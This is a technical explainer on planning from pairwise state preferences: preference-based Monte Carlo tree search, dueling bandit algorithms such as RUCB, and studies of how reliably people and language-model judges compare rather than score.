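# Planning from pairwise preferences over states: comparison costs, search-tree size and circular preferences

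## What does it mean to plan by comparing states?

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing what to do by looking ahead at where the available moves lead. Most planning algorithms need a number for how good each resulting situation is, and they pick the moves that lead to the highest numbers on average. A preference-based planner can still simulate the future, but instead of a number for each simulated future, it only gets to know which of two is better. *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen, Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2018) brought this idea to tree search by combining two older lines of research, planning by random simulation and learning from pairwise comparisons.

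### States, actions and rollouts

*Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2021) uses the example of a platform game in which a character runs to the right and has to jump over deadly gaps. A state is a situation the agent can be in, which here means where the character stands and whether it is alive. An action is a move available in that state, here *jump* or *stand still*. A policy is a rule that gives the move, or the probability of each move, in every state. For example, a policy might include the rule "jump whenever a gap is one step ahead."

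A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, the probability δ(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a numerical reward r(s) that the agent receives on reaching s. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted a little.

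A planner needs a simulator, or forward model, that takes a state and an action and returns a possible next state. It does not need explicit transition probabilities. One simulated move is a forward-model call, and researchers often measure computing budgets in these calls because this measure does not depend on the hardware. A rollout is a simulated run of moves from some state to an end state or a depth limit. In the simplest version, the moves are random.

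### Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) plans by repeated rollouts. It grows a search tree with the current state as its root and actions as its branches, mainly where results look promising. Each round has four steps.

1. *Selection.* From the root, the algorithm follows actions down the tree until it reaches a state with a successor that is not yet in the tree.
2. *Expansion.* It adds one such successor as a new node. (Some versions add all of them.)
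3. *Simulation.* It plays a rollout from the new node. The states along the rollout do not enter the tree; only the result matters.
4. *Backpropagation.* It carries the result back up the path it came down, and updates every node on the way.

The result of a two-player game can be a single number. *Learning to Play* (2026), a reinforcement-learning textbook, uses +1 for a win by the first player, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

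The selection step has to balance two aims: to use the action that has done best so far, and to try the others often enough to find out whether they are better. The standard rule is the UCT formula. In each node the algorithm picks the action a with the highest value of

UCT(a) = X̄(a) + 2C · √(2 ln n / n(a))

Here X̄(a) is the average reward of the rollouts that went through a, n is the number of visits to the node, n(a) is the number of times the algorithm chose a there, and C controls how much the algorithm explores. A common choice is C = 1/√2, which guarantees convergence when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The second term is a bonus for actions tried less often. Suppose that after 100 visits the planner has tried *jump* 10 times, with an average of 0.49, and *stand still* 90 times, with an average of 0.50. The bonuses are about 1.36 and 0.45, so the planner tries *jump* next despite its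 lower average. As visits to both actions increase, the bonuses shrink and the choice comes to depend on the averages.

Those averages depend on values the designer chose. If the jump succeeds seven times in ten, and death is worth 0, the present position 0.5 and the far side of the gap 0.7, the average for *jump* is 0.49, so the planner stands still. If the designer had given the far side a value of 0.8, the average would be 0.56 and the planner would jump, even though the game is the same. Researchers have called the first kind of behaviour cowardly. It occurs when a few deaths pull the average of a usually good action below that of a safe action that makes no progress.

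The problem is worse in long games, where a rollout rarely reaches an end state. Planners then stop the rollout early and score the state it reached with a heuristic, a hand-made evaluation function. Joppen and colleagues observe that a perfect heuristic would make planning trivial. Real heuristics contain errors, and the search can get stuck in states they overrate.

### Taking the numbers away

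If nobody can supply r(s), there may still be a preference relation over states, which records which of two states is better but not by how much. The notation s ≻ s′ means that s is better than s′. Two states are incomparable if the judge neither prefers one to the other nor calls them equal, as when a judge cannot weigh a fast, unsteady robot against a slow, steady one. Incomparability differs from equality because the judge has given no verdict. When a judge finds two endings equally good, a planner can count that verdict as half a win for each.

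A preference relation is transitive if A ≻ B and B ≻ C always imply A ≻ C. Preferences based on a single score for each state are always transitive, but preferences based on pairwise judgments need not be. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) mentions a judge who compares a robot's states on position, speed and stability, and prefers the state that is better on two of the three. Suppose state A scores 3, 2 and 1 on these features, B scores 2, 1 and 3, and C scores 1, 3 and 2. Then A beats B on position and speed, B beats C on position and stability, and C beats A on speed and stability. Each judgment is reasonable, but together they are circular and so not transitive. Majority voting can produce the same result even when every voter has a transitive ranking, which is known as Condorcet's paradox.

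Colaço Carr and colleagues also show exactly when preferences can be expressed as rewards. They write the strength of a preference as a preference margin M(s, s′), a signed number with M(s, s′) = −M(s′, s). Any reward function gives a margin by subtraction, M(s, s′) = r(s) − r(s′). Margins can be converted into a reward function only if they add up, so that M(A, C) = M(A, B) + M(B, C). In the robot's circle, both terms on the right are positive but M(A, C) is negative, so no reward function fits. Pairwise preferences are therefore strictly more general than rewards.

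An ordinal reward is intermediate between a numerical reward and a pairwise preference. It gives each state a grade on an ordered scale whose steps have no numerical size, such as *lost*, *still playing*, *won*. A planner cannot add or average these grades, because the scale does not define whether the step from *lost* to *still playing* is as large as the step from *still playing* to *won*. But each grade belongs to a single state, so the planner can store it and later compare it with the grade of any other state. These comparisons are never circular, because all the grades are on one scale.

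A verdict on a pair of states gives less information than a number or a grade. It attaches no value to either state alone, so the planner needs another comparison when it encounters a third state. Numbers can always be converted into grades, and grades into verdicts. The reverse conversions require extra assumptions, such as those of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a hidden score and derives win probabilities from score differences.

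### Why settle for verdicts?

One motive for comparing states is that assigning them any numbers may commit the planner to a trade-off nobody wants to assert. Joppen and Fürnkranz give the example of a medical treatment after which a patient is healthy, unchanged or dead. Set *healthy* to 1, *dead* to 0 and *unchanged* to some number u in between. A treatment that cures with probability p and otherwise kills has an average value of p, so a planner that maximises the average will treat whenever p is greater than u. With u = 0.9, it accepts one death for more than nine cures; with u = 0.99, it requires more than ninety-nine. Every choice of u fixes a rate of exchange between cures and deaths, whereas the ordering *healthy* ≻ *unchanged* ≻ *dead* does not.

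But the planner's decision rule can bring the rate back. A planner that takes whichever action more often gives the better outcome will treat whenever p is above one half. Joppen and Fürnkranz concede that such a planner would accept deaths in 49 percent of cases. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) describes the same weakness with money-like payoffs. An action that gains 1 nine times in ten and loses 20 otherwise has an average loss of 1.1, but it beats a certain 0 in nine comparisons out of ten, so a learner that counts wins will choose it.

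*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that this loss is unavoidable. For example, one policy may answer a first question better, while another answers a second question better. Two people who agree on which answers are better but disagree about which question matters more will produce identical comparison data and want different policies, so no procedure that uses only these data can satisfy both. The treatment example is therefore a good argument against made-up numbers, but it gives little reason to think that comparisons remove the trade-off. Where someone can state and defend the stakes, a planner should probably use them.

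Verdicts have the advantage of not depending on the exact values assigned to states. In the platform game, *jump* wins seven times in ten whether the far side is worth 0.7 or 0.8, and any other change to the values that keeps their order gives the same count.

The other motive is practical. The reason given on TU Darmstadt's project page on *Preference-based Monte Carlo Tree Search* is that picking the better of two options is considerably easier than estimating an exact value for each. Researchers have tested this empirical claim a good deal.

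### Do judges compare better than they score?

The assumption that people compare more reliably than they rate is old in psychology; *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) traces comparative judgment to Thurstone in 1927. A common explanation, found in the meta-analysis *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, is that people interpret the same rating scale differently.

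People can make fewer errors when they compare two items directly than when they score each one. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each task, they randomly assigned 100 participants either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items, then converted the numbers into comparisons. Direct comparison had the lower error rate in all seven tasks. The rates were 17 percent against 46 for distances between cities, 6 against 18 for areas of circles, and 29 against 31 for advertising taglines, where "error" could only mean disagreement between participants. Comparing was also faster in every task. Evidently people do not compare by scoring both items and subtracting. If they did, scores should be at least as good as comparisons, since two scores show which item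 is larger and processing data never adds information.

The gain from using comparisons depends on asking people to make them. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) instead derived comparisons from existing human ratings, then trained one model on the ratings and another on the comparisons. The comparison-trained model did slightly worse, with a rank correlation of 0.800 against 0.811. A comparison yields only one bit, while a score can yield several. Shah and colleagues prove, for a standard noise model, that comparisons are therefore better overall only when their errors are rare enough.

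Recent studies of experts point the same way, with complications. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge answers to 30 legal tasks, which a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. In direct comparisons the lawyers chose the higher-level answer 66.9 percent of the time. When they scored answers against a checklist of criteria, the higher-level answer came out ahead 54.2 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes and the median scoring 4.7. Better answers also tended to be longer, however, and a follow-up that reversed the lengths suggested that about two thirds of the comparisons' edge over chance went with length. (In legal work, length may of course be part of quality.)

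In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, both by comparing them and by rating them. Agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, but the researchers still needed the ratings to define what a given score meant.

A planner may need thousands of comparisons, so a program, perhaps a language model, will often make them. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers. The share of pairs that tied fell from 59.8 percent when GPT-5 scored the answers separately to 3.9 percent when it compared them directly. Accuracy rose from 60.5 to 80.6 percent, counting a tie as half right. The improvement did not carry over to every test in which the judge had to pick one answer out of four.

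Yu's experiment is the closest to planning. Two Gemini models read descriptions of what happened after a given moment in a simulated lunar landing, which is nearly what a tree-search planner would show them. Judged by the simulator's true rewards, the models picked the better outcome about 65 and 66 percent of the time when they compared two outcomes directly, and 57 and 55 percent of the time when they scored each one separately. When two outcomes were nearly equal, both methods were close to chance.

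Other results favor absolute scores over pairwise comparison. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took answers that a model judge had rejected and rewrote them in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style. The judge's verdict flipped in about 35 percent of cases when it compared answers in pairs, and in 9 percent when it gave absolute scores. When two answers were constructed to be equal in quality, their scores tied at least 84 percent of the time, but the judge almost always picked a winner when comparing them directly.

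This fits Landesberg's finding better than it first appears. A judge that must compare two options rarely declares a tie, which helps when one is really better but does harm when they differ only in style. Repeating the comparison reduces random error but doesn't remove a consistent preference for flattery. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to compare the same closely matched answers 50 times and found that 13.6 percent of verdicts went against the majority. A majority vote needed 11 repeats on average to match the 50-trial result with 95 percent probability.

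So the practical motive holds for many judges, most clearly when the states differ by a fair amount, but a planner often has to choose between states that differ only slightly.

### Three costs

Even if every comparison is correct, planning by comparing states has drawbacks that ordinary MCTS does not. One is the number of comparisons. With ten actions, MCTS has a first estimate of each after ten rollouts, but comparing every pair takes (10 · 9)/2 = 45 comparisons, and this number grows with the square of the number of actions.

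Comparing states also makes the search tree larger. A comparison needs two possible futures, so preference-based Monte Carlo tree search (PB-MCTS), a 2018 algorithm, follows two actions at each node where MCTS follows one. Joppen and Fürnkranz calculate that a path of n nodes becomes a subtree of 2ⁿ − 1 nodes, so a path of 10 nodes becomes a subtree of 1,023.

Pairwise preferences can also be circular. If action A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then no action beats all the others, however many comparisons the planner makes.

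## How does the planner choose which two actions to compare?

Ten actions form 45 pairs, and 36 of those pairs leave out the best action. A planner that compares every pair equally often therefore uses four fifths of its comparisons on pairs without the best action. It does better if it uses the results so far to shift its comparisons toward pairs that could still change its decision. Research on dueling bandits is about how to do this.

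### From slot machines to duels

In the ordinary multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces K slot machines with unknown average payouts, plays one per round, and wants to lose as little as possible while finding out which machine is best. UCT treats every node of a search tree as such a problem, with actions as machines and rollout results as payouts.

In 2009 Yue and Joachims, in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, replaced the payout with a duel, in which the player picks two options and learns only which one won. They were thinking of search engines, where a click doesn't measure the quality of a ranking on any scale. But an engine can merge the results of two ranking methods into one list and record which method's results the user clicks. Their version searched a continuous range of options. A planner needs the version with a finite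 list of K options, which Yue, Broder and colleagues described the same year in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*.

Each pair of actions i and j has a fixed but unknown probability p(i, j) that i wins a duel against j, and p(j, i) = 1 − p(i, j). Action i beats action j if p(i, j) > 1/2. With K actions, a dueling bandit has K(K − 1)/2 unknown win probabilities, compared with K unknown averages in an ordinary bandit.

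The usual measure of performance is regret. Let Δ(i) be the best action's win probability against i, minus one half. The regret of a duel between i and j is (Δ(i) + Δ(j))/2, and total regret is the sum over all rounds. A duel has zero regret only when the best action duels itself. Such a duel gives no information, but the algorithm uses it to commit to an action. In that case, a search engine would show one ranking, and a planner would run one rollout instead of two.

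Regret is a less suitable measure for a planner than for a search engine, where bad rankings harm users. Simulating a bad move only wastes computing time, and at the root all that matters is which action the planner finally takes. Regret matters more deeper in the tree, because a node that keeps simulating bad actions passes a misleading estimate of the position's value to its parent.

### What counts as the best action?

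When each action has an average payout, the best action is the one with the highest average. With duels, "best action" has at least three reasonable definitions.

- The *Condorcet winner* beats every other action. It need not exist.
- A *Copeland winner* beats the largest number of other actions. At least one always exists, and there may be several. A Condorcet winner is always the only Copeland winner.
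- The *Borda winner* has the highest Borda score, which is its average probability of beating a randomly chosen rival.

These can disagree even when there is no circle. Each row below gives one action's probability of beating the others.

| | against X | against Y | against Z | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| **Y** | 0.45 | – | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| **Z** | 0.45 | 0.05 | – | 0.25 |

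X beats both rivals, so it is the Condorcet winner. Y is the Borda winner because it beats Z by a wide margin. Removing Z gives X the higher Borda score, 0.55 against 0.45, although nothing about X or Y has changed.

Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, give two reasons for looking for the Condorcet winner. First, people who have to choose between the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner prefer the Condorcet winner, and how each does against other options is then irrelevant. Second, finding the Borda winner needs no special algorithm, because an ordinary bandit algorithm will find it if playing an action means comparing it with a random rival and counting a win as a reward of 1.

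The first reason carries over to planning fairly well. Many games offer moves that are nearly always useless, such as walking into a wall, and it would be odd if their presence decided between two good moves. But the case for the Condorcet winner is weaker when its margins are tiny. In *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, Wu and Liu (2016) describe one action that beats every rival 50.1 percent of the time and another that loses narrowly to it but always beats everything else. They concede that the Borda winner may be the better target in this situation. Joppen and Fürnkranz chose the Borda winner as the target of their ordinal planner.

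Whether a Condorcet winner exists is an empirical question. Zoghi and colleagues tested this on subsets of 64 ways of ranking search results. At every subset size, the chance that a subset had a Condorcet winner was above 97 percent. The chance that the whole subset could be put in a consistent order fell quickly as the subset grew, because some of the rankers beat each other in circles. A circle that doesn't include the winner is not a problem for an algorithm that only has to find the winner. We can't infer from data on search rankings how often the moves in a game have a Condorcet winner.

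### RUCB, step by step

Zoghi and colleagues proposed RUCB (relative upper confidence bound) to find the Condorcet winner. It applies the idea behind UCT to pairs, using an optimistic estimate of every uncertain quantity and making it less optimistic as data come in. Each round t goes as follows.

1. *Look up the record.* The algorithm keeps a win matrix, a table whose entry w(i, j) is the number of times i has beaten j. The number of duels between the two is n(i, j) = w(i, j) + w(j, i).
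2. *Compute an upper bound for each ordered pair.* The bound is the observed win rate plus a bonus for uncertainty:

   u(i, j) = w(i, j)/n(i, j) + √(α ln t / n(i, j))

The exploration constant α sets the size of the bonus. Pairs that have never been compared get a bound of 2, so a lack of data cannot rule an action out. An action's bound against itself is always ½.
3. *Find the candidates.* An action is a candidate if its bound against every rival is at least ½, so it could still be the Condorcet winner.
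4. *Pick a champion.* The algorithm draws a candidate at random. If an earlier round left only one candidate, the algorithm stores that action and picks it half the time for as long as it remains a candidate.
5. *Pick the hardest competitor.* This is the action j with the highest bound u(j, c) against the champion c.
6. *Hold the duel* and add the result to the win matrix.

If no candidate is left, as can happen when preferences are circular, the algorithm picks the champion at random from all the actions.

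Step 3 resolves uncertainty in favor of the would-be champion, so that the algorithm does not discard a good action after a few unlucky duels. Step 5 instead favors the challengers, so that the algorithm compares the champion with the rival most likely to beat it.

### A worked example

Suppose that A beats B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.7, while B beats C with probability 0.5. A is then the Condorcet winner. Let α be 0.51, as Zoghi and colleagues did in their experiments, and assume for simplicity that every pair has been compared equally often and that the observed win rates equal the true ones.

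| Duels per pair | Round t | Bonus | Bound of B against A | Bound of C against A | Candidates | Next duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.72 | A, B, C | A–B or A–C |
| 100 | 300 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.47 | A, B | A–B |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.36 | A | A–A |

After 10 duels per pair, the bonus is so large that any of the three could be the winner. If A or B becomes champion, it duels the other; if C does, it duels A. After 100 duels per pair, C's bound against A is 0.30 + 0.17 = 0.47, so C drops out. B's is 0.57, so B stays in. After 1,000 duels per pair, B's bound has fallen to 0.46, so only A is left. Both rivals' bounds against A are now below ½, which is A's bound against itself, so A is its own hardest competitor and duels itself.

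With these win rates, C drops out after about 68 duels per pair and B after about 356. B takes longer because it loses to A by half the margin that C does. The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of duels, so detecting half the margin takes four times as many duels, and the slow growth of ln t adds some more.

RUCB would not choose a duel between B and C in any of the three rows. The equal split in the example gave that pair a third of all duels, but RUCB would have used most of those duels on other pairs.

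In step 5, Zoghi and colleagues break ties at random but do not let the champion win a tie, so an action duels itself only when every rival's bound against it is strictly below ½. Even the only remaining candidate may not meet this condition. For example, C might have dropped out because it lost to B, while its bound against A was still at least ½. A would then have to duel C before it could duel itself. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a survey by Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), gives a formula for this step that excludes the champion from the pool of opponents. Taken literally, the formula would force A to duel an inferior action in every round, and regret would grow in proportion to time.

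### How fast does regret grow?

A run of self-duels eventually ends. Self-duels add to t but not to the number of duels between A and B, so B's bonus slowly rises again. In the example, B's bound is below ½ as long as A and B have met more than 51 ln t times. Each new duel between them is therefore followed by self-duels until t has grown by about 2 percent. If the observed win rates stay at their true values, A and B will have met about 350 times by round 1,000 and about 700 times by round 1,000,000.

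This is why RUCB's regret grows with the logarithm of time. Zoghi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, regret after T rounds is at most a constant plus

Σ 2α (Δ(j) + 4Δmax) / Δ(j)² · ln T,

where the sum runs over every action j except the best, and Δmax is the largest gap. The sum has K − 1 terms, so for gaps of similar size the part that grows with time is proportional to K. That is surprisingly good, since there are about K²/2 win probabilities to learn. The reason is that in the long run the algorithm has to keep checking only the K − 1 pairs that include the best action. The memory in step 4 makes this work. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues' 2013 preprint of the same title described a simpler RUCB that drew its champion from all the candidates with equal odds. In the 2014 version, once the best action has duelled itself, it is champion at least half the time.

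The constant in the bound grows roughly with the square of K, at least for larger values of α, so Busa-Fekete and colleagues give the bound as order K² + K log T. For a planner, which may have only a few hundred rounds at a node, the K² term may well matter more than the K log T term.

There is also a gap between the theorem and the experiments. The theorem's constant contains a term raised to the power 1/(2α − 1), which is the 50th power when α = 0.51. For the three actions of the worked example and δ = 0.1, the constant is about 10¹⁹⁸, so the guarantee is uninformative for any run a computer could complete. With α = 2 the constant drops to about 5,900, but the algorithm explores much more. A related bound on average regret requires α to be greater than 1.

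The evidence for α = 0.51 is therefore experimental. Zoghi and colleagues ran RUCB on sets of 16, 32 and 64 search rankers, 100 times each, for up to 4.5 million duels. Its average regret was less than half that of Condorcet SAVAGE, the better of the two earlier algorithms they tested, and its worst run performed much better than Condorcet SAVAGE's best.

### Exploring first and committing later

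Most of the early algorithms explore until they are confident of the best action and then commit to it, whereas RUCB mixes the two. Interleaved Filter, the algorithm of Yue and colleagues, takes one action as a reference and has it duel all the others in turn. It drops any action that clearly loses to the reference. An action that clearly beats the reference replaces it, and the process continues until one action is left. Condorcet SAVAGE draws pairs at random and drops the loser whenever the margin is wide enough.

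How confident the algorithm must be before it commits to an action depends on how many rounds remain, because a wrong commitment adds regret in every later round. The standard solution is to allow an error probability of 1/T, where T is the total number of rounds (the horizon). A mistake adds at most about T to the regret and happens with probability 1/T, so on average it adds no more than about 1. But the algorithm has to know T before it starts. If the guess is too high, it explores for longer than it should, and if the guess is too low, time runs out before it has found the best action.

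The doubling trick can get around this by starting with a small guess for the horizon and, each time that horizon runs out, restarting with a guess twice as large. Each restart adds regret proportional to the logarithm of its own horizon. Since there are about log T restarts, the total grows with (log T)² instead of log T. RUCB doesn't need this trick, because its bonus depends only on the number of rounds so far, and Zoghi and colleagues' bound holds at every round.

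### Sampling instead of bounding

RUCB treats every action as a possible winner until the data nearly rule it out. Wu and Liu's Double Thompson Sampling instead chooses actions using randomly sampled win rates, with more plausible values sampled more often. For each pair of actions, it keeps a probability distribution over the true win rate. If A has won 6 of 10 duels against B, A's win rate has a beta distribution that peaks at 0.6 but still gives some weight to values below 0.5.

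In each round, the algorithm uses upper bounds like RUCB's to remove actions that are unlikely to be Copeland winners. It then draws a random win rate for every pair and picks the remaining action that beats the most rivals in this draw. To choose an opponent, it excludes rivals that are almost certain to beat that action, draws new win rates for the others against it, and picks the one with the highest rate. The first action is also a candidate, with its rate fixed at ½, so it duels itself if all the other draws are lower.

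In the worked example, after 10 duels per pair, a random draw puts B ahead of A with probability 0.27 and C ahead of A with probability 0.11. Once the algorithm has picked A, it therefore duels A against itself about 64 percent of the time. RUCB, by contrast, never allows this at that point.

The upper bounds are still necessary. Wu and Liu describe a case where the best action beats every other by a small margin, while the runner-up wins its other comparisons by large margins. Without the bounds, random draws would often favor the runner-up, and the algorithm could keep choosing it for a long time. Duels against the true winner eventually push the runner-up's upper bound below ½, which removes it from consideration.

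Wu and Liu prove that the regret of Double Thompson Sampling is of order K² log T in general, and K log T + K² log log T when there is a Condorcet winner. They count regret in Copeland scores, so the constants can't be compared with RUCB's. In their experiments on artificial and real data, the algorithm had clearly lower regret than earlier ones, including RMED. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015) had proved in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* that RMED's regret matches, in the long run, the lowest that any algorithm can achieve.

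### Turning duels back into payouts

Another approach is to choose the actions with ordinary bandit algorithms. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) gives several ways to do this. One of them, MultiSBM, keeps a separate ordinary bandit for each action, which searches for actions that beat it. The second action in each duel becomes the first action in the next, whether it won or lost, and its bandit chooses the opponent. For example, if B was the second action in the last duel, B's bandit might choose A as the opponent. B's bandit then records a payout of 1 for A if A wins and 0 otherwise, and A's bandit chooses the opponent for the next duel.

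Ailon and colleagues show that the total regret of the K bandits is, in the long run, about that of one ordinary bandit, rather than the K times as much one might expect. As the bandits learn to propose the best action, it becomes the first action of more and more duels, so the bandit assigned to that action gets most of the training and the others add little to the total.

The proof assumes that every action has a hidden average utility and that its chance of beating another action rises linearly with the difference between their utilities. The worked example above violates this assumption. B and C are evenly matched, so they would need equal utilities, but then A would have to beat both equally often, and it does not. The algorithm can still run when the assumption fails, but the proof's guarantee no longer applies.

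A simpler method, Sparring, uses two ordinary bandit algorithms. One chooses the first action, the other chooses the second, and the one whose action wins the duel gets a reward of 1. Ailon and colleagues compared five algorithms in 16 settings with six actions each, including one setting based on win rates from a working search engine. Sparring had the lowest regret in all 16, but they could not prove a regret bound for it, because each bandit's rewards depend on the other's choices, which change as the other learns. *Dueling Bandits (2022)* describes a later variant of MultiSBM, called MultiSBM-Feedback, with about half the regret.

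MultiSBM is also practical for planning because it can be run with one new action per round instead of two. Joppen and Fürnkranz, who used it as a baseline, do this by comparing the outcome of each new action with the outcome of the previous one.

### Why a tree node cannot fix its horizon

A search tree has a dueling bandit at each node, and the number of rounds each one will get isn't known in advance because it depends on the results of the search. In a search of 1,000 iterations, the root gets 1,000 visits, but one of its children may get 900 and another 5. An exploration schedule set for 1,000 visits would barely begin at the child with 5, while one set for 5 visits would make the child with 900 commit to an action almost immediately. The search may also have to stop early, for instance when a move is due in a game.

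Joppen and colleagues say they built PB-MCTS on RUCB because most algorithms for dueling bandits explore for a number of iterations fixed in advance, and nobody can fix that number for each node. This rules out explore-first methods, but Double Thompson Sampling and MultiSBM can also run without a horizon, and either could replace RUCB in the tree.

RUCB can be stopped at any time, but its results may not be useful if it stops early. In the worked example, it could not exclude any of three actions after 30 duels, and many nodes in a search tree have fewer visits than that. Joppen and colleagues multiply the bonus by an adjustable factor, which is equivalent to allowing any α above zero, and they tried values from 0.1 to 1. Small values make the search settle on an action at a node sooner, but RUCB's proofs require α to be greater than ½.

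The proofs also assume that win probabilities stay the same, but in a tree they change. As the search explores the positions after an action, it finds better continuations, so the action may begin to win duels it used to lose. The regret bounds for a single dueling bandit therefore do not apply to a node in the tree. The logarithm that keeps regret low also makes the search slow to detect such a change. At a node with the win rates of the worked example, B would get a new duel only about once in 200 visits by the 10,000th visit, even if B had become the better move.

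## How does tree search work when its only feedback is comparisons?

PB-MCTS, the algorithm of Joppen and colleagues, runs a dueling bandit at every node of the search tree. It follows both actions the bandit picks and compares where they lead. Otherwise it is similar to ordinary MCTS.

### What happens at a node

Each node stores its own win matrix and its last champion. The search performs four steps when it reaches a node.

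1. *Choose a pair.* RUCB's upper bounds determine a champion and its hardest competitor.
2. *Follow both actions.* For each action, the simulator produces a next state. If that state is already in the tree, the whole procedure runs again there and hands back one outcome. If the state is new, the search adds it to the tree and plays a rollout of random moves. The last state of the rollout is the outcome.
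3. *Compare once.* The judge compares the two outcomes. The winning action gets one win over the other in the matrix, or each gets half a win if the outcomes are equally good.
4. *Return one outcome.* The node passes one of the two outcomes to its parent, which uses it in its own comparison.

Joppen and colleagues slightly modify how RUCB chooses a pair, by allowing smaller values of α and changing which action a node stores. RUCB stores an action only when no other candidates remain. A PB-MCTS node stores the most recent champion, which has a 50 percent chance of being champion again if it is still a candidate. The other candidates share the remaining 50 percent equally, so a champion with rivals lasts two visits on average.

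If the champion is also selected as its own competitor, the node follows only that action, makes no comparison and returns the single outcome, but still counts the visit. Joppen and colleagues define the t in RUCB's bonus as the number of observed preferences, but it must be the number of visits. Otherwise, once a node had only one candidate left and paired it with itself, t would stop increasing and the node would choose that action on every later visit.

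### One iteration on a small tree

The 8-puzzle, for example, is a 3 × 3 grid with eight numbered tiles and one blank square. Suppose the blank is in the centre, so it can move up, down, left or right. The tree so far contains the starting position and the four positions one move away. The judge prefers positions that look closer to the solution. The table gives these distances in moves, but the planner receives only the judge's verdicts.

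| Node | Pair it follows | Distances of the two outcomes | Win recorded | Outcome returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After *up* | *left*, *right* | 4 and 20 | *left* over *right* | 4 |
| After *left* | *up*, *down* | 6 and 8 | *up* over *down* | 6 |
| Start | *up*, *left* | 4 and 6 | *up* over *left* | – |

At the root, RUCB picks *up* as champion and *left* as its hardest competitor. The position after *up* is already in the tree and has its own matrix, from which RUCB picks the pair *left* and *right*. Both moves lead to new positions, which the search adds to the tree before playing a rollout from each. The rollout after *left* ends 4 moves from the solution, and the one after *right* ends 20 moves from it. The node records a win for *left* and returns the position where that rollout ended. The same happens after the starting move *left*, where the better rollout ends 6 moves from the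 solution. The root then compares the two returned positions and records a win for *up*. If *up* had won three of its five earlier duels against *left*, it has now won four of six.

The iteration took four rollouts and three comparisons, whereas ordinary MCTS would have used one rollout. Each extra level doubles the number of rollouts if the search follows two different actions at every node.

The two algorithms could also favor different moves given these four rollouts. The average distance is 12 after *up* and 7 after *left*, so a planner that averaged them would favor *left*. PB-MCTS favors *up* because the node below it discarded the bad outcome. That makes sense if the outcomes differ because *left* is a better move than *right* after *up*, since the agent can choose *left*. If one random rollout was just luckier than the other, these rollouts provide little evidence for favoring *up*.

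### Details to settle before coding it

The printed pseudocode increases w(a₁, a₂) when a₂ has the better outcome, although the text defines w(i, j) as the number of times i wins against j. The selection rule relies on the text's definition, so the mistake is presumably in the pseudocode. A program that copied the pseudocode literally would count every loss as a win and search for the action that loses to all the others.

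The update also has no rule for incomparable outcomes, which Joppen and Fürnkranz list as a possible verdict in their later description of PB-MCTS. If the program leaves the matrix unchanged after such a verdict, a pair of actions whose outcomes the judge can never compare keeps the highest possible upper bound. The search may then repeat the same useless duel whenever one of the two actions is the node's champion. Counting the verdict as a tie would prevent this, but it would treat incomparable outcomes as equally good.

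The pseudocode describes a single iteration, so it doesn't show how to choose a move when the budget runs out. The 2013 version of RUCB by Zoghi and colleagues ends by returning the action that beats the most others according to the win matrix. The same rule would work at the root of the tree.

### Why only one outcome goes up

If each node passed both outcomes to its parent, the root in the example above would receive two outcomes from each side and could make four comparisons instead of one. With five levels, it would receive 16 from each side and could make 256.

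Joppen and colleagues reject this because the newest iteration could then outweigh all the earlier ones. Those 256 comparisons would come from only 32 rollouts, many of which might have gone badly by chance, but RUCB would count them as 256 separate duels. With α = 0.51, its exploration bonus would shrink to about 0.1 after a single iteration, so the search would stop exploring at that node before it had the many samples that Monte Carlo methods need to average over.

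Repeated updates of one pair cause another problem. If the search has explored one action much less than the other, its outcomes are a poor guide to what it can achieve, and a burst of losses could give it an undeservedly bad record. RUCB rarely compares the same pair many times in a row, because the results tend to change either the champion or its hardest competitor. Joppen and colleagues therefore let each node make one comparison per visit and pass on one outcome. (Joppen and Fürnkranz's later summary has PB-MCTS comparing "all trajectories", which could be mistaken for the design they had rejected.)

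### Which outcome should it be?

The rule for choosing the outcome is the return policy. Joppen and colleagues considered four:

- return the outcome that won the comparison, or a random one after a tie (the *best preference policy*);
- return the outcome of the action with the better record in the updated win matrix;
- choose at random, with odds that depend on the win matrix;
- choose completely at random.

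They chose the best preference policy because it had "a substantial advantage" in preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures.

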